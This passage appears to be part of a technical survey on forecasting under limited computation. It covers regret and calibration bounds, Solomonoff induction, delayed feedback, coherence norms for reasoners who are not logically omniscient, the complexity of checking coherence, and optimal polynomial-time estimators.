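There are 2^100 programs of 100 bits, but the bound for 10,000 days rises only from 186 to 589, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of experts, N. For programs of k bits, ln N is k ln 2, so doubling the length to 200 bits raises the bound only to 833. A forecaster can also include programs of every length by giving longer ones less starting weight. *Online-to-PAC Conversions* (2023) credits the basic regret bound to Vovk, to Littlestone and Warmuth, and to Freund and Schapire, and adapts it to unequal starting weights. If an expert starts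 with a share w of the total weight, ln(1/w) replaces ln N in the regret bound against that expert.

The rule has to run every expert every day, which is as infeasible for 2^100 programs as searching through 2^100 hypotheses. Each extra bit of program length doubles the work, so the computation grows exponentially with program length, while the regret bound grows slowly.

A cleverer algorithm can't always avoid this. Suppose the experts are pseudorandom functions and one of them generates the outcomes. That expert loses nothing, and the exponential weights rule would soon find it, because the others lose about half the time. But under the usual cryptographic assumptions, a polynomial-time forecaster can only guess, so her regret grows by about 0.5 a day. So no polynomial-time forecaster can guarantee a regret bound against all short programs.

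### Solomonoff's error bound

Solomonoff induction extends the list of experts to every computable hypothesis about a sequence of bits and mixes their predictions, with more weight on hypotheses that have shorter programs. Suppose the shortest program that prints the sequence has k bits. If the predictor gives probability a to the bit that actually comes next, its error on that bit is 1 − a. The sum of its errors over the whole infinite sequence is at most k ln 2 plus a constant.

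Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, give the short standard proof for a close variant. If the predictor gives probability a to the actual bit, its error on that bit is 1 − a, which is at most ln(1/a). The total error is therefore at most ln(1/P), where P is the product of these probabilities and so the probability the predictor gave to the whole sequence. The program that prints the sequence is one of the hypotheses in the mixture and has weight of about 2^(−k), so P can't be much smaller than 2^(−k), and the total error can't be much larger than k ln 2.

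For k = 100 the bound is about 69 plus the constant, which depends on the programming language but not on the sequence. Because one hypothesis is exactly right here, the bound stays the same however long the sequence runs, whereas the regret bound for 2^100 experts grows with √T.

This finite-time guarantee limits the total error but not when the errors happen. For example, a very short program can print 10^100 zeros and then 1s forever. The predictor will be almost certain of another zero just before the first 1 appears.

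No computer can run this predictor, because no program can have a finite total error on every computable sequence. For any program that predicts bits, there is a computable sequence in which each bit is the one to which the program assigns the lower probability, or 0 if the probabilities are equal. The program's error on this sequence is at least 0.5 at every step, so its total error reaches 5,000 within 10,000 steps. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, explains that Solomonoff's probabilities are in general only limit-computable.

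The bound also requires the whole sequence to be computable. Suppose every second bit repeats the one before it, as in 00 11 00 00 11, and coin tosses decide the rest. No short program prints this sequence, but a good predictor should still get every second bit right. Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane showed in 2011 that Solomonoff's predictor learns to predict such bits in the limit, if we rescale its probabilities for 0 and 1 to add up to 1. They gave no rate of convergence, and their proof relied on a result that its discoverers had shared only privately.

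Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that if a k-bit program recognises the pattern, the sum of the squared errors on the bits that the pattern fixes is at most a constant times k^4 × 2^(2k). They don't know whether a bound polynomial in k exists. The sum of the unsquared errors has no constant bound. With some computable patterns, the errors in the first N bits can add up to at least a constant times log N / (log log N)², for infinitely many N. These results are compatible because errors can have an infinite sum while their squares have a finite one, as with errors of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, whose squares add up to about 0.64.

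A much better bound holds for classification, where the inputs can be anything and only the labels follow a rule. A simple program might tell black-and-white films from colour ones even though no simple program generates the films. If a k-bit program computes the labels within a fixed computable time limit, the sum of squared errors on the labels is at most a constant times k³ (log k)^4. For k = 100, ignoring the constants, this is about 2 × 10^9, compared with 1.6 × 10^68 for patterns in general. Part of the difficulty comes from having to predict the films as well as the labels. A variant of Solomonoff's predictor that assigns probabilities only to labels again has a total error of at most k ln 2 plus a constant.

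Kusum obtains a bound linear in k for selected bits by using a model of computation in which programs can consult a reflective oracle. This oracle answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it, and it may answer at random in borderline cases where any fixed answer would lead to a contradiction. The sum of squared errors on the selected bits is then at most (k + C)(ln 2)/2 for some constant C, or about 35 plus a constant for k = 100. The predictor also learns every computable sequence, so no ordinary program can compute the predictor's output.

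### Calibration error

Regret bounds need a list of rivals. Calibration doesn't, because it compares a forecaster's probabilities directly with the frequency of the outcomes. Dagan, Golowich and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, define calibration error over T days as follows. For each probability p that the forecaster uses, let n(p) be the number of days on which she announces p and m(p) the number of those days on which it rains. The calibration error is

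- the sum of |m(p) − p × n(p)| over all p.

Suppose a forecaster says 30% on 50 days and it rains on 20 of them. Those days add |20 − 15| = 5 to her calibration error. If she says 70% on 50 other days and it rains on 33, those add |33 − 35| = 2. Her calibration error after 100 days is 7, or 0.07 a day.

A forecaster who doesn't randomise can't keep this error small against an opponent who knows her method. The opponent makes it rain whenever she says less than 50% and keeps it dry otherwise. Every forecast is then off by at least 0.5, always in the same direction for a given probability, so her calibration error is at least T/2. In 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that randomising solves the problem, provided the opponent must choose the weather before seeing that day's forecast. Their forecaster's expected calibration error is at most a constant times T^(2/3), so her expected error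 per day goes to zero.

Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound*, outlines a simpler method that Foster published in 1999. It can be carried out by dividing the range from 0 to 1 into m equal intervals and announcing only their midpoints. With ten intervals, a forecast of 25% stands for the interval from 20% to 30%. If it has rained on 15 of the 40 days with this forecast, the excess is 3 rainy days, because the upper end allows 12. A forecast of 35% stands for the interval from 30% to 40%. If it has rained on 8 of the 30 days with this forecast, the shortfall is 1 rainy day, because the lower end requires 9.

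If some interval has neither an excess nor a shortfall, the forecaster announces its midpoint. Otherwise, some interval with an excess must lie directly below one with a shortfall, because the lowest interval can't have a shortfall and the highest can't have an excess. She then picks one of these two at random, with odds that balance the excess against the shortfall, and announces its midpoint. In the example, she says 25% with probability 1/4 and 35% with probability 3/4.

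This works because it limits the expected growth of the sum of the squares of all the excesses and shortfalls. If it rains, a forecast of 25% increases the excess of 3 by 0.7, and a forecast of 35% reduces the shortfall of 1 by 0.7. Apart from the squares of these changes, the expected effects on the sum are 1/4 × 2 × 3 × 0.7 = 1.05 and −3/4 × 2 × 1 × 0.7 = −1.05, which cancel. The effects also cancel if it stays dry. The squares of the changes add at most 1 a day, so the expected sum of squares is at most T after T days. The m excesses and shortfalls then have an expected total of at most √(mT). Announcing midpoints adds at most T/(2m) to the calibration error. With m = T^(1/3), the bound is 1.5 × T^(2/3). For a million days, the forecaster uses 100 intervals and has an expected calibration error of at most 15,000, or 0.015 a day.

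Nobody improved on the exponent 2/3 for more than two decades. The table gives the main results for this error measure, with all constants set to 1.

| Result | Kind of bound | Exponent of T | Value for T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foster and Vohra, 1998 | Some forecaster achieves it | 0.667 | 10,000 |
| Coin tosses | No forecaster can beat it | 0.5 | 1,000 |
| Qiao and Valiant, 2021 | No forecaster can beat it | 0.528 | 1,472 |
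| Dagan and colleagues, 2024 | No forecaster can beat it | 0.544 | 1,834 |
| Dai and Fishelson, 2026 | Some forecaster achieves it | 0.663 | 9,498 |

Dagan and colleagues were the first to get the exponent below 2/3, by letting the forecaster offset earlier errors. Suppose it has rained on more than 70% of the days when she said 70%, and the chance of rain today is 40%. If she says 70% today, her surplus of rainy days at that forecast shrinks by 0.3 on average.

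They use a game on a row of n cells, each standing for a forecast probability, to study how many errors can be left unrepaired. In each round, one player points to an empty cell. The other may erase any minus signs to the left of that cell and any plus signs to the right, and must then put a plus or a minus in it. A plus means that it rained too often when the forecaster gave that probability, and a minus means that it rained too rarely. If the second player can keep the number of signs left after n rounds below a constant times n^(1−ε), then some forecaster has a calibration error of at most a constant times T^(2/3 − ε/18). They prove that the second player can do this for some positive ε but don't give its value.

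Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*, find a better strategy for the game and obtain 0.662942288, the first explicit exponent below 2/3. Over a million days, this improves on T^(2/3) by only 5%, so the unstated constants could easily outweigh the improvement.

Their proof first assumes that the forecaster knows the true chance of rain each day, then uses a minimax theorem to show that some forecaster can do as well without knowing it. The theorem doesn't give an efficient way to compute her forecasts. Zhang gives an algorithm that gets below 2/3 by an unspecified amount in time of order T^(7/2) log T. This is polynomial, but a million days would take about 2 × 10^22 steps, or roughly 600,000 years at a billion steps a second.

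Much better bounds are possible when error is measured by calibration distance, the smallest total change to the forecasts that would make them perfectly calibrated. Ji and Gu (2026) point out in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* that the usual calibration error can change greatly after tiny changes to the forecasts. If it rains on exactly half of T days, a forecaster who always says 50% has no calibration error. If she adds a different tiny amount to each forecast, the error jumps to about T/2 because no two forecasts are the same. Her calibration distance stays small, since undoing those tiny changes would make her forecasts perfectly calibrated again.

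In 2025, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues gave a deterministic forecaster whose calibration distance after T days is at most 2√T + 1 on every sequence of outcomes, or 2,001 after a million days. Ji and Gu prove that no forecaster can guarantee a bound that grows more slowly than √T. In their proof, an opponent makes the chance of rain slightly higher than 50% when it has rained more than the forecasts implied, and slightly lower when it has rained less. To reduce a surplus of rain, the forecaster must announce a probability higher than the true chance, which makes her forecasts too extreme. If she instead lets the surplus grow to √T/3, the opponent makes it rain every day from then on, and the surplus can never shrink.

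### The base-rate forecaster

Even perfect calibration guarantees very little. Dagan and colleagues give the example of a place where it rains every day in the first half of a period and never in the second. A forecaster who says 100% throughout the first half and 0% throughout the second is perfectly calibrated, but so is one who says 50% every day. Similarly, if half the arithmetical claims on a list are true, someone who gives each one a probability of 50% is perfectly calibrated without doing any arithmetic.

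A worse problem is that a forecaster can improve her calibration by making a false forecast that offsets old errors. If she knows that the chance of rain is 40%, she might improve her calibration by saying 70%, although anyone who relies on her forecast that day would be better off with the truth. Calibration shows that events given a certain probability happen about that often on average, but it doesn't show that the forecaster has used the evidence she has.

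The forecaster who always says 50% can fail to meet a regret bound if the list includes an expert who predicts better. In the example with two halves, an expert who says 100% and then 0% loses nothing over 10,000 days, while she loses 5,000. She would also fail a requirement to be calibrated on many subgroups of days at once, since she is badly calibrated on the first half.

### When the answers come late

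All these bounds assume that the forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast. This is reasonable for weather but not for logic, where the answer arrives only after someone finishes the calculation or finds a proof. Logical inductors can handle such delays, but they are guaranteed to be calibrated only in the limit.

A fixed delay in receiving answers raises the bound on regret, but the daily average still goes to zero as T grows. Suppose each answer arrives just in time for the forecast 100 days later. The forecaster can run 100 copies of the exponential weights rule and use them in turn, so that each copy receives the answer to its last question before its next forecast. With 1,000 experts and 10,000 days, each copy makes 100 forecasts and has a regret of at most 18.6. The total is at most 1,858, or 0.19 a day.

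Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016), in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, consider feedback delays that grow without limit. They want to model a learner who sees the results of small computations and must predict those of much larger ones, such as whether the 10^n-th digit of pi is a 7. Because it is unclear which probabilities are correct for such digits, they mostly study random outcomes, whose correct probabilities are well defined.

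They first prove that low regret can be impossible. Suppose a forecaster predicts a series of fair coin tosses. She has to predict the first coin once before seeing how it lands, the second 10 times, the third 100 times, and the fourth 1,000 times. The right forecast is always 50%. If the loss is the square of the distance between forecast and outcome, this forecast loses 0.25 each time, or 277.75 over the first 1,111 forecasts. A gambler who is always certain of heads loses nothing on each forecast if the coin lands heads and 1 if it lands tails. If the fourth coin lands heads, the gambler has lost at most 111, all of it on the first three coins. The correct forecaster then has a regret of at least 166.75, which is 15% of the number of forecasts.

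If there is also a second gambler, who is always certain of tails, no forecaster can avoid the problem. Whatever she says about a coin, it lands on the side that her average forecast didn't favour with probability at least one half, and she then has a large regret against one of the gamblers. This can happen with every new coin, and each coin accounts for about 90% of all forecasts so far, so her expected regret per forecast doesn't go to zero. The same kind of clustering can give a logical inductor a bad record even when its probabilities are right.

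Giving later forecasts less weight would help with these particular coins, but not if the forecaster has to predict coin k a total of 10^(10^k) times. Garrabrant and colleagues instead compare forecasters only on widely spaced questions. For each pair of forecasters on its list, their algorithm, EvOp, looks for a question on which the two probabilities differ by more than some margin. It waits for the answer before looking for another, so the gamblers can win or lose only once per coin. EvOp scores each pair on these questions and follows the forecaster whose worst score against any rival is best, with a handicap for those further down the list.

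If some forecaster on the list gives the correct probabilities for a subsequence of the questions, and the answers to those questions all eventually arrive, then the gap between EvOp's loss and that forecaster's loss on the subsequence provably tends to zero. This holds even though EvOp isn't given the forecaster or the subsequence in advance. But there is no guarantee if the best forecaster on the list is good but not correct. The theorem about exponential weights holds however bad the best expert is.

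Garrabrant and colleagues also bound the time this takes for a finite list of forecasters who always make a prediction and never stop disagreeing. The bound depends on two functions, one that limits the delay before an answer and one that limits the wait for the next disagreement. Applying them alternately gives a time by which EvOp has probably settled on the correct forecaster for good, and the number of rounds needed grows with the logarithm of the required reliability. Starting from 1, if each round turns n into 10n, 20 rounds lead to 10^20. If each round turns n into 2^n, five rounds lead to 2^65536, a number with 19,729 digits. Garrabrant and colleagues write that to call these bounds "weak" is "an understatement." There is no bound if some of the computations never finish.

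The ordinary regret bound still applies to a forecaster who waits for each answer before taking another question, but T then counts answers instead of days. In the earlier example with slow proofs, a forecaster who starts with sentence 10 does not get her second answer until day 2^1024, so a regret bound of 186 after 10,000 answers is no use to her.

Garrabrant and colleagues left open whether EvOp's guarantee extends from random outcomes to actual computations. They expected it to hold for sequences that look random to every forecaster on the list, but had no satisfactory definition of that condition for forecasters with limited computing time. *Logical Induction* gave a market-relative definition of pseudorandomness later the same year. EvOp also treats each question separately, so its designers had no reason to expect its probabilities for "this program outputs 1" and "this program does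 not output 1" to add up to nearly 1.

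## Coherence for a reasoner who has not worked out the consequences

A forecaster can have low regret and good calibration while her probabilities contradict something she has already proved, because both measures compare her forecasts with outcomes, not with her other forecasts. Other standards apply to a whole set of probabilities at one moment and require only that they be coherent given what she has deduced so far.

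### Probabilities that change through thought alone

The statistician I. J. Good argued that a person's probabilities can reasonably change when she thinks, even if she observes nothing new. In *Dynamic Probability, Computer Chess, and the Measurement of Knowledge* (1977), he called such probabilities dynamic. For example, a chess program revises its estimate of White's chances as it searches further ahead, although the position hasn't changed and the rules already determine the result of perfect play. Ordinary coherence requires logically equivalent claims to have the same probability, but Good required this only once the person has seen that they are equivalent.

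Savage stated the difficulty in *Difficulties in the Theory of Personal Probability* (1967). Someone who has to bet on a distant digit of pi must compute the digit to comply with the ordinary theory, even if computing it costs more than she could win. He asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, and suspected that this would lead to paradox.

Hacking replied the same year in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*. He replaced logical possibility with personal possibility, which roughly covers everything that a particular person doesn't know to be false. The laws of probability then apply only where she knows the relevant logical facts:

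- If she knows that A is a logical truth, P(A) = 1. If she knows that it is a logical falsehood, P(A) = 0.
- If she knows which sentences are the disjunction and the conjunction of A and B, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

Hacking pointed out that a person can know p, and know that p implies q, without knowing q, because she may never have considered the two together.

Gaifman's *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004) limits a person to reasoning with a finite set of sentences. Her probabilities must be coherent only relative to proofs within that set. Suppose A implies B, but every proof of this uses a lemma outside the set. Then P(A) may be greater than P(B). If adding the lemma to the set completes a proof, P(A) can no longer exceed P(B), even if she hasn't noticed the proof. The deductions she has to respect are limited because,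 with 1,000 sentences in the set, a proof that never repeats a line has at most 1,000 lines.

### Which losses count

Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, develops Hacking's idea into a full theory. A Dutch book loses money in every possible world, so the force of the argument depends on which worlds we include. Pettigrew includes every world that the person's observations and reasoning haven't yet ruled out, even if it is logically impossible. For this purpose, a world only has to make each sentence she has an opinion about true or false. His norm, Personal Probabilism, is:

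- A person's probabilities must be a weighted average of the truth values (1 for true, 0 for false) in the worlds she has not ruled out.

De Finetti proved that these are exactly the probabilities for which no set of bets loses money in all of those worlds.

Pettigrew's example has three sentences, A, B and C, where C is in fact "A or B". Someone who hasn't looked at how the sentences are built must consider eight possible worlds, and she can coherently assign any probabilities to the sentences, even 0.9 to A and 0.1 to C. Once she learns that C is "A or B", four worlds remain, and P(C) must be at least as large as each of P(A) and P(B) and no larger than their sum. If she then learns that A and B exclude each other, three worlds remain and P(C) must equal P(A) + P(B).

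Suppose she gives A a probability of 0.6, B 0.5 and "A or B" 0.9. These probabilities are acceptable until she learns that A and B cannot both be true, because 0.9 lies between 0.6 and 1.1. A bookmaker now sells her a one-dollar ticket on A for 60 cents and one on B for 50 cents, and buys a one-dollar ticket on "A or B" from her for 90 cents. She has paid 20 cents more than she received.

| World | Her tickets pay | She owes | Her result | Weight implied by her probabilities |
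|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A is true | $1 | $1 | −$0.20 | 0.4 |
| Only B is true | $1 | $1 | −$0.20 | 0.3 |
| Neither is true | $0 | $0 | −$0.20 | 0.1 |
| Both are true | $2 | $1 | +$0.80 | 0.2 |

If A and B exclude each other, the last row is impossible and she is certain to lose 20 cents. But until she knows this, the bets look fair to her, since 0.2 × $0.80 = 0.8 × $0.20. A bookmaker who doesn't know it either would be risking 80 cents to win 20, so only one who does know can count on the money. MacFie (2017) takes up this point in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* by modelling arbitrage on unproved mathematical statements among traders with limited computing power.

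### Changing probabilities after a deduction

When she learns that A and B exclude each other, she has to change at least one of her probabilities. Pettigrew's rule is to drop the worlds she has ruled out and scale up the remaining weights until they add up to 1. She divides the three weights by 0.8, which gives 0.5 for A, 0.375 for B and 0.875 for "A or B".

She could also move to the nearest coherent probabilities, about 0.533 for A, 0.433 for B and 0.967 for "A or B". But if she plans to do this, a bookmaker can guarantee a profit by starting to bet with her before either of them knows whether A and B exclude each other. Suppose she will learn either that A and B are both true or that they exclude each other. At her current prices, she sells 60 tickets on A and 40 on "A or B", and buys 40 on B. This brings in $36 + $36 − $20 = $52. If A and B are both true, she owes $100 and collects $40,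 so she loses $8. If they exclude each other, the bookmaker sells her 100 tickets on A at her new price, for $53.33. Her tickets then pay exactly what she owes in every remaining case, so she loses $53.33 − $52 = $1.33. Pettigrew proves that a plan avoids such losses only if it follows a rule he calls superconditioning.

Logical discoveries can also support scientific theories, and an account that assumes logical omniscience can't represent this. Pettigrew discusses an example that Daniel Garber used in 1983. Astronomers already knew about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit when Einstein worked out that his equations of gravitation entailed it. Let H be the theory and E the anomaly, of which everyone is certain. Suppose someone gives these weights to the four remaining possibilities:

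| | H entails E | H does not entail E |
|---|---|---|
| H is true | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| H is false | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Her probability for H is 0.3. When she learns that H entails E, only the first column is left and her probability for H rises to 0.5. It rises only because "H entails E" is a separate sentence with its own probability. Ruling out the world where H is true and E is false would change nothing, since she already gives that world probability 0.

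### The charge of permissiveness

Until someone proves an implication, these standards place few constraints on the probabilities of the sentences involved. Sinan Dogramaci objects that any logical truth might seem false to somebody, so a rule that requires certainty only about what a person has established requires nothing. Pettigrew replies that there may be no logical truth of which everyone must be certain, but it doesn't follow that nobody has to be certain of anything. A logic teacher who has proved many times that "p implies q" entails "not q implies not p" is irrational if she gives the entailment a probability of 0.5 in a moment of confusion.

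Someone who never reasons never rules out a world, so she seems to escape criticism for being lazy. Pettigrew, following Hacking, answers with a theorem that Good published in 1967. If learning something takes no time or effort, then by a person's own probabilities, learning it before a decision never lowers the expected value of her choice, and raises it if she might choose differently as a result. If thinking does take time or effort, she should still do it whenever the expected gain outweighs them.

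Suppose the person with probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9 can pay $55 for a ticket that pays $100 if A is true. Without further thought, she buys it and expects to gain $5. If she first works out whether A and B are both true, she has a 0.2 probability of finding that they are, in which case she buys the ticket and gains $45. Otherwise her probability for A drops to 0.5 and she declines. Thinking first raises her expected gain to $9, so it is worth $4 to her. If the thinking would cost her less than $4 and she doesn't do it, she is irrational.

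This answers the charge about laziness reasonably well, but it works less well when the person has few opinions. If she had no probability for "A or B", the weight on "both are true" could be anything from 0.1 to 0.5, and the thinking could be worth anything from nothing to $17.50. Pettigrew says that she is obliged to think only if it pays under every possible weighting, so even a cost of $1 would excuse her. Savage's worry also applies again, because working out that the thinking is worth $4 takes thought too. An observer can use the test to judge when ignorance is irrational, but the ignorant person may lack the resources to apply it. The test requires logical omniscience of a reasoner who can deduce everything without effort, and Pettigrew counts this in the test's favour.

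Personal Probabilism can also be too strict. It requires certainty about any sentence that is true in every world a person hasn't ruled out. Pettigrew says a person can't have ruled out every world where a sentence is false without realising it, but this is doubtful. Suppose someone learns p, and so rules out the worlds where p is false. She also learns that p implies q, and so rules out the worlds where p is true and q is false. q is true in every remaining world, so Personal Probabilism requires her to be certain of it, even though she may never have put the two facts together. This is the kind of ignorance that Hacking wanted to excuse. Pettigrew could say that the person hasn't ruled out the second set of worlds until she combines the facts. But then it is unclear why learning that C is "A or B" rules out four worlds immediately.

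The most serious gap in Hacking's and Pettigrew's standards is that they don't explain why some of the probabilities they allow seem bad. A person who knows only that a distant digit of pi is one of ten possibilities can give 0.91 to the digit being a 7 and 0.01 to each of the others. Her probabilities add up to 1, and the rule about laziness doesn't apply if computing the digit would take too much computation, but most people would think that 0.91 is a bad probability for the 7. In the standards' defense, ordinary coherence is just as permissive about horse races. MacFie finds a similar subjectivity in Doron Zeilberger's "semi-rigorous proofs", which would establish mathematical claims with high probability instead of certainty.

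### Degrees of incoherence

If limited reasoners are bound to be incoherent somewhere, it would be useful to know how incoherent they are. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane measured this by the largest sure loss that a bookmaker can force on someone, divided by the size of the bets. Without the division, the measure would depend on the stakes, since a loss of 20 cents on one-dollar tickets would become $200 on thousand-dollar tickets.

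The largest sure loss depends on how the size of the bets is measured. If each ticket can be worth at most $1, the person with probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9 can be made to lose up to 20 cents for certain once the exclusion is known. This matches the smallest total change in her probabilities that would make her coherent, which is 0.2 and could be made by lowering the probability of A from 0.6 to 0.4. If instead all the tickets together can be worth at most $1, the largest sure loss is 6.7 cents. This matches the smallest limit on the change to each probability that still lets her become coherent, which is about 0.067.

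The two measures can rank people differently. Suppose someone else gives each of 20 unrelated claims a probability of 0.50 and its negation 0.52. Her sure loss is 40 cents with a limit of $1 on each ticket, which makes her more incoherent than the first person. It falls to 1 cent with a limit of $1 on the total, which makes her less incoherent.

A sure loss matters only to someone who bets, but moving towards coherence can also improve accuracy. Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel studied how accuracy changes as a person approaches coherence. In *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, Konek reports Staffel's result that any incoherent probabilities can be moved towards coherence in a way that is guaranteed both to improve their accuracy and to reduce the sure loss.

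The table measures inaccuracy as the sum of the squared distances between the three probabilities and the truth values, so lower numbers are better.

| Probabilities of A, B, "A or B" | Only A true | Only B true | Neither true | Both true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.600, 0.500, 0.900 (original) | 0.420 | 0.620 | 1.420 | 0.420 |
| 0.567, 0.467, 0.933 (halfway to the nearest coherent ones) | 0.410 | 0.610 | 1.410 | 0.477 |
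| 0.533, 0.433, 0.967 (nearest coherent ones) | 0.407 | 0.607 | 1.407 | 0.540 |
| 0.400, 0.500, 0.900 (only A changed) | 0.620 | 0.420 | 1.220 | 0.620 |
| 0.500, 0.375, 0.875 (Pettigrew's rule) | 0.406 | 0.656 | 1.156 | 0.656 |

If A and B exclude each other, moving her probabilities halfway to the nearest coherent ones improves accuracy in all three possible worlds and cuts the sure loss from 20 cents to 10. Lowering only the probability of A makes her coherent, but much less accurate if A is true. Pettigrew's rule also makes her less accurate if only B is true, although it has the best expected accuracy by the weights she has left. The last column shows that if she is wrong about the exclusion, every one of these changes makes her less accurate. So the guaranteed improvement, like the sure loss, depends on a logical fact that she may not know.

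According to Konek, Staffel's argument needs a small change. He measures how well probabilities guide action with the same kind of scoring rule he uses for their accuracy. If the two rules are similar enough, some way of approaching coherence is guaranteed to improve both the accuracy of the probabilities and how well they guide action.

New evidence makes comparisons between incoherent people harder. *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* (2021) points out that Bayesian updating can make an incoherent person more or less incoherent, depending on the data. Suppose she knows that A and B exclude each other but gives A a probability of 0.6, B 0.5 and "A or B" 0.9, and then learns whether "A or B" is true. If it is true, she divides all three by 0.9, which gives 0.667, 0.556 and 1, and her sure loss on one-dollar tickets rises from 20 to 22 cents. If it is false, all three drop to 0 and she is perfectly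 coherent. She would have followed the same rule in both cases, so it seems unfair to call her more rational in the second.

### What coherence costs

Mercier and colleagues show that coherent probabilities for all the sentences of arithmetic are uncomputable. Even for a short list of sentences, checking whether the probabilities are coherent can be very hard. This problem is in NP, the class of problems for which a polynomial-time program can confirm any "yes" answer when given a suitable hint. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a polynomial-time method for solving it would yield one for every other problem in NP. P ≠ NP is the widely believed conjecture that no NP-complete problem has a polynomial-time method.

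In 1988, Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou proved that deciding whether a finite list of probabilities is coherent is NP-complete. The problem is NP-hard because it includes satisfiability, the standard example of an NP-complete problem, as a special case. Suppose each condition in a list is built with "and", "or" and "not" and is given a probability of 1. These probabilities are coherent exactly if some world makes all the conditions true, and deciding whether such a world exists is the satisfiability problem.

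The other half shows that a hint exists. If n probabilities are coherent, they are a weighted average of the truth values in at most n + 1 worlds. With 100 basic claims, there are about 1.3 × 10^30 worlds, but someone who is given the right 51 worlds and their weights can quickly confirm that the probabilities of 50 sentences built from those claims are coherent.

Hacking's weakening doesn't remove this difficulty. In Pettigrew's model of learning, someone who has learned how each sentence on her list is built from the basic claims has ruled out every logically impossible world. For her, Personal Probabilism is the same as ordinary coherence and just as hard to check.

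Approximate Bayesian inference is hard too, as Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 for Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how uncertain quantities depend on each other. A small example shows why. Toss n fair coins to choose true or false for each of the n variables in a formula, and toss one more coin separately. A light goes on in two cases:

- The extra coin lands heads and the formula is true.
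- The extra coin lands tails and so do all the others.

If k of the 2^n possible choices make the formula true, the probability that the extra coin landed heads, given that the light is on, is k/(k + 1). This is 0 if the formula can never be true and at least 0.5 if it can. Anyone who could always estimate this probability to within 0.2 could therefore solve the satisfiability problem.

Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, proves similar results for decisions. Suppose a patient is equally likely to be ill or healthy, and a doctor must decide whether to treat the patient. The right choice is worth 4 and the wrong one 1. The doctor sees the result of a test and has a program that describes exactly how the test works. The program takes the patient's condition and some random bits and prints a result. But the doctor has not been told how likely each result is for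 ill and healthy patients.

Treating the patient whatever the test shows guarantees at least a quarter of the best achievable expected value after every result. Liu proves that if P ≠ NP, no deterministic polynomial-time method can guarantee a larger fraction for all tests, even if each test has only two possible results. Requiring good performance only on average doesn't help in general. Ignoring the test is worth 2.5 on average, or 62.5% of the 4 that a doctor with full information would get. Under another standard assumption, no efficient method can guarantee a higher percentage of the best achievable average for every test.

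There is an exception when the number of possible results is limited. The doctor can then run the program many times for both conditions, count how often each result appears, and choose accordingly. She might misjudge a rare result, but this has little effect on her average. Liu shows that with a known polynomial limit on the number of results, this sampling gets within any chosen positive margin of the best average, with any fixed level of confidence below certainty.

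These are all worst-case results, so they show that every fast method fails on some inputs, but not how common those inputs are. Liu's hard tests have a difficult logical formula built into them, which ordinary medical tests presumably don't. Checking 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9 takes one addition, and inference in a Bayesian network is fast if the diagram is a tree with a modest number of values at each point. Programs routinely solve engineering satisfiability problems with many thousands of variables.

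Success on familiar problems doesn't show that typical instances of every problem are easy. Cryptography relies on problems whose random instances are believed to be hard. The hardness results are a good reason not to demand full coherence from every limited reasoner on every question, but they don't excuse errors on easy questions.

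## Probabilities that no limited test can improve

Assigning a probability of 0.91 to the claim that a distant digit of pi is a 7 breaks no law of probability, but a series of such forecasts would soon prove inaccurate. If a forecaster assigns 0.91 to a 7 at each of 1,000 distant positions, about 100 of the digits will turn out to be 7s, and lowering every forecast to 0.1 would clearly improve them. Complexity theorists have built standards on this kind of check, which a forecaster meets if no test within a given limit on computation finds a systematic error in her forecasts.

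### The best forecasts a fast program can make

*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) begins with a bet on a licence plate. A friend sees the number 7614829 on a passing car and offers odds of 10 to 1 that it is composite. Neither person can factor it mentally. About 1 in 16 whole numbers of this size is prime. Checking that the number isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5 takes seconds and multiplies the probability that it is prime by 2, 3/2 and 5/4, to about 24%. (Kosoy rounds earlier and gets 22%.) The bet is worth taking at those odds, although it would lose, because the number is 271 × 28,099.

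In the general setting, a problem has two parts. For each size k there is a probability distribution over questions, such as random k-digit numbers, and a function f gives the right answer to each question, 1 for yes and 0 for no. An estimator P is a program that runs in time polynomial in k and outputs a forecast. It is optimal if, for every other polynomial-time program Q,

- the average of (P − f)² is at most the average of (Q − f)² plus ε(k),

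where ε(k) is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than 1/k, 1/k² and every other power of this kind.

Suppose an estimator gives a 24% chance of being prime to every number near 7,614,829 that passes the three divisibility checks. Its average squared error on those numbers is about 0.181. A program that also divides by 7 can give 0 to the multiples of 7 and 28% to the rest, which lowers the error to 0.171. Neither program is optimal, because computer scientists have had a polynomial-time test for primality since 2002. An optimal estimator must therefore be right about almost all large numbers.

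A forecast can be optimal even when no fast program can find the answer. A one-way function h is easy to compute but hard to invert. Suppose that h never gives the same output for two inputs, and that someone picks random k-bit strings x and y and publishes only h(x) and y. The forecaster must estimate the probability that x and y both have a 1 in an odd number of positions. The published strings determine the answer, but Kosoy proves that always forecasting 1/2 is optimal. A fast program with a noticeably smaller squared error could be turned into one that guesses the answer noticeably more than half the time, and a standard theorem of cryptography rules that out.

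### Errors uncorrelated with every fast test

Kosoy also states the standard in terms of tests. A test S is a fast program that reads a question and its forecast and outputs a number between −1 and 1. I will call the average of S × (f − P) the correlation c between the test and the errors. For example, if S is 1 for numbers ending in 5 and 0 for all others, c is negative when the forecasts for numbers ending in 5 are too high on average. The standard requires c to be negligible for every test.

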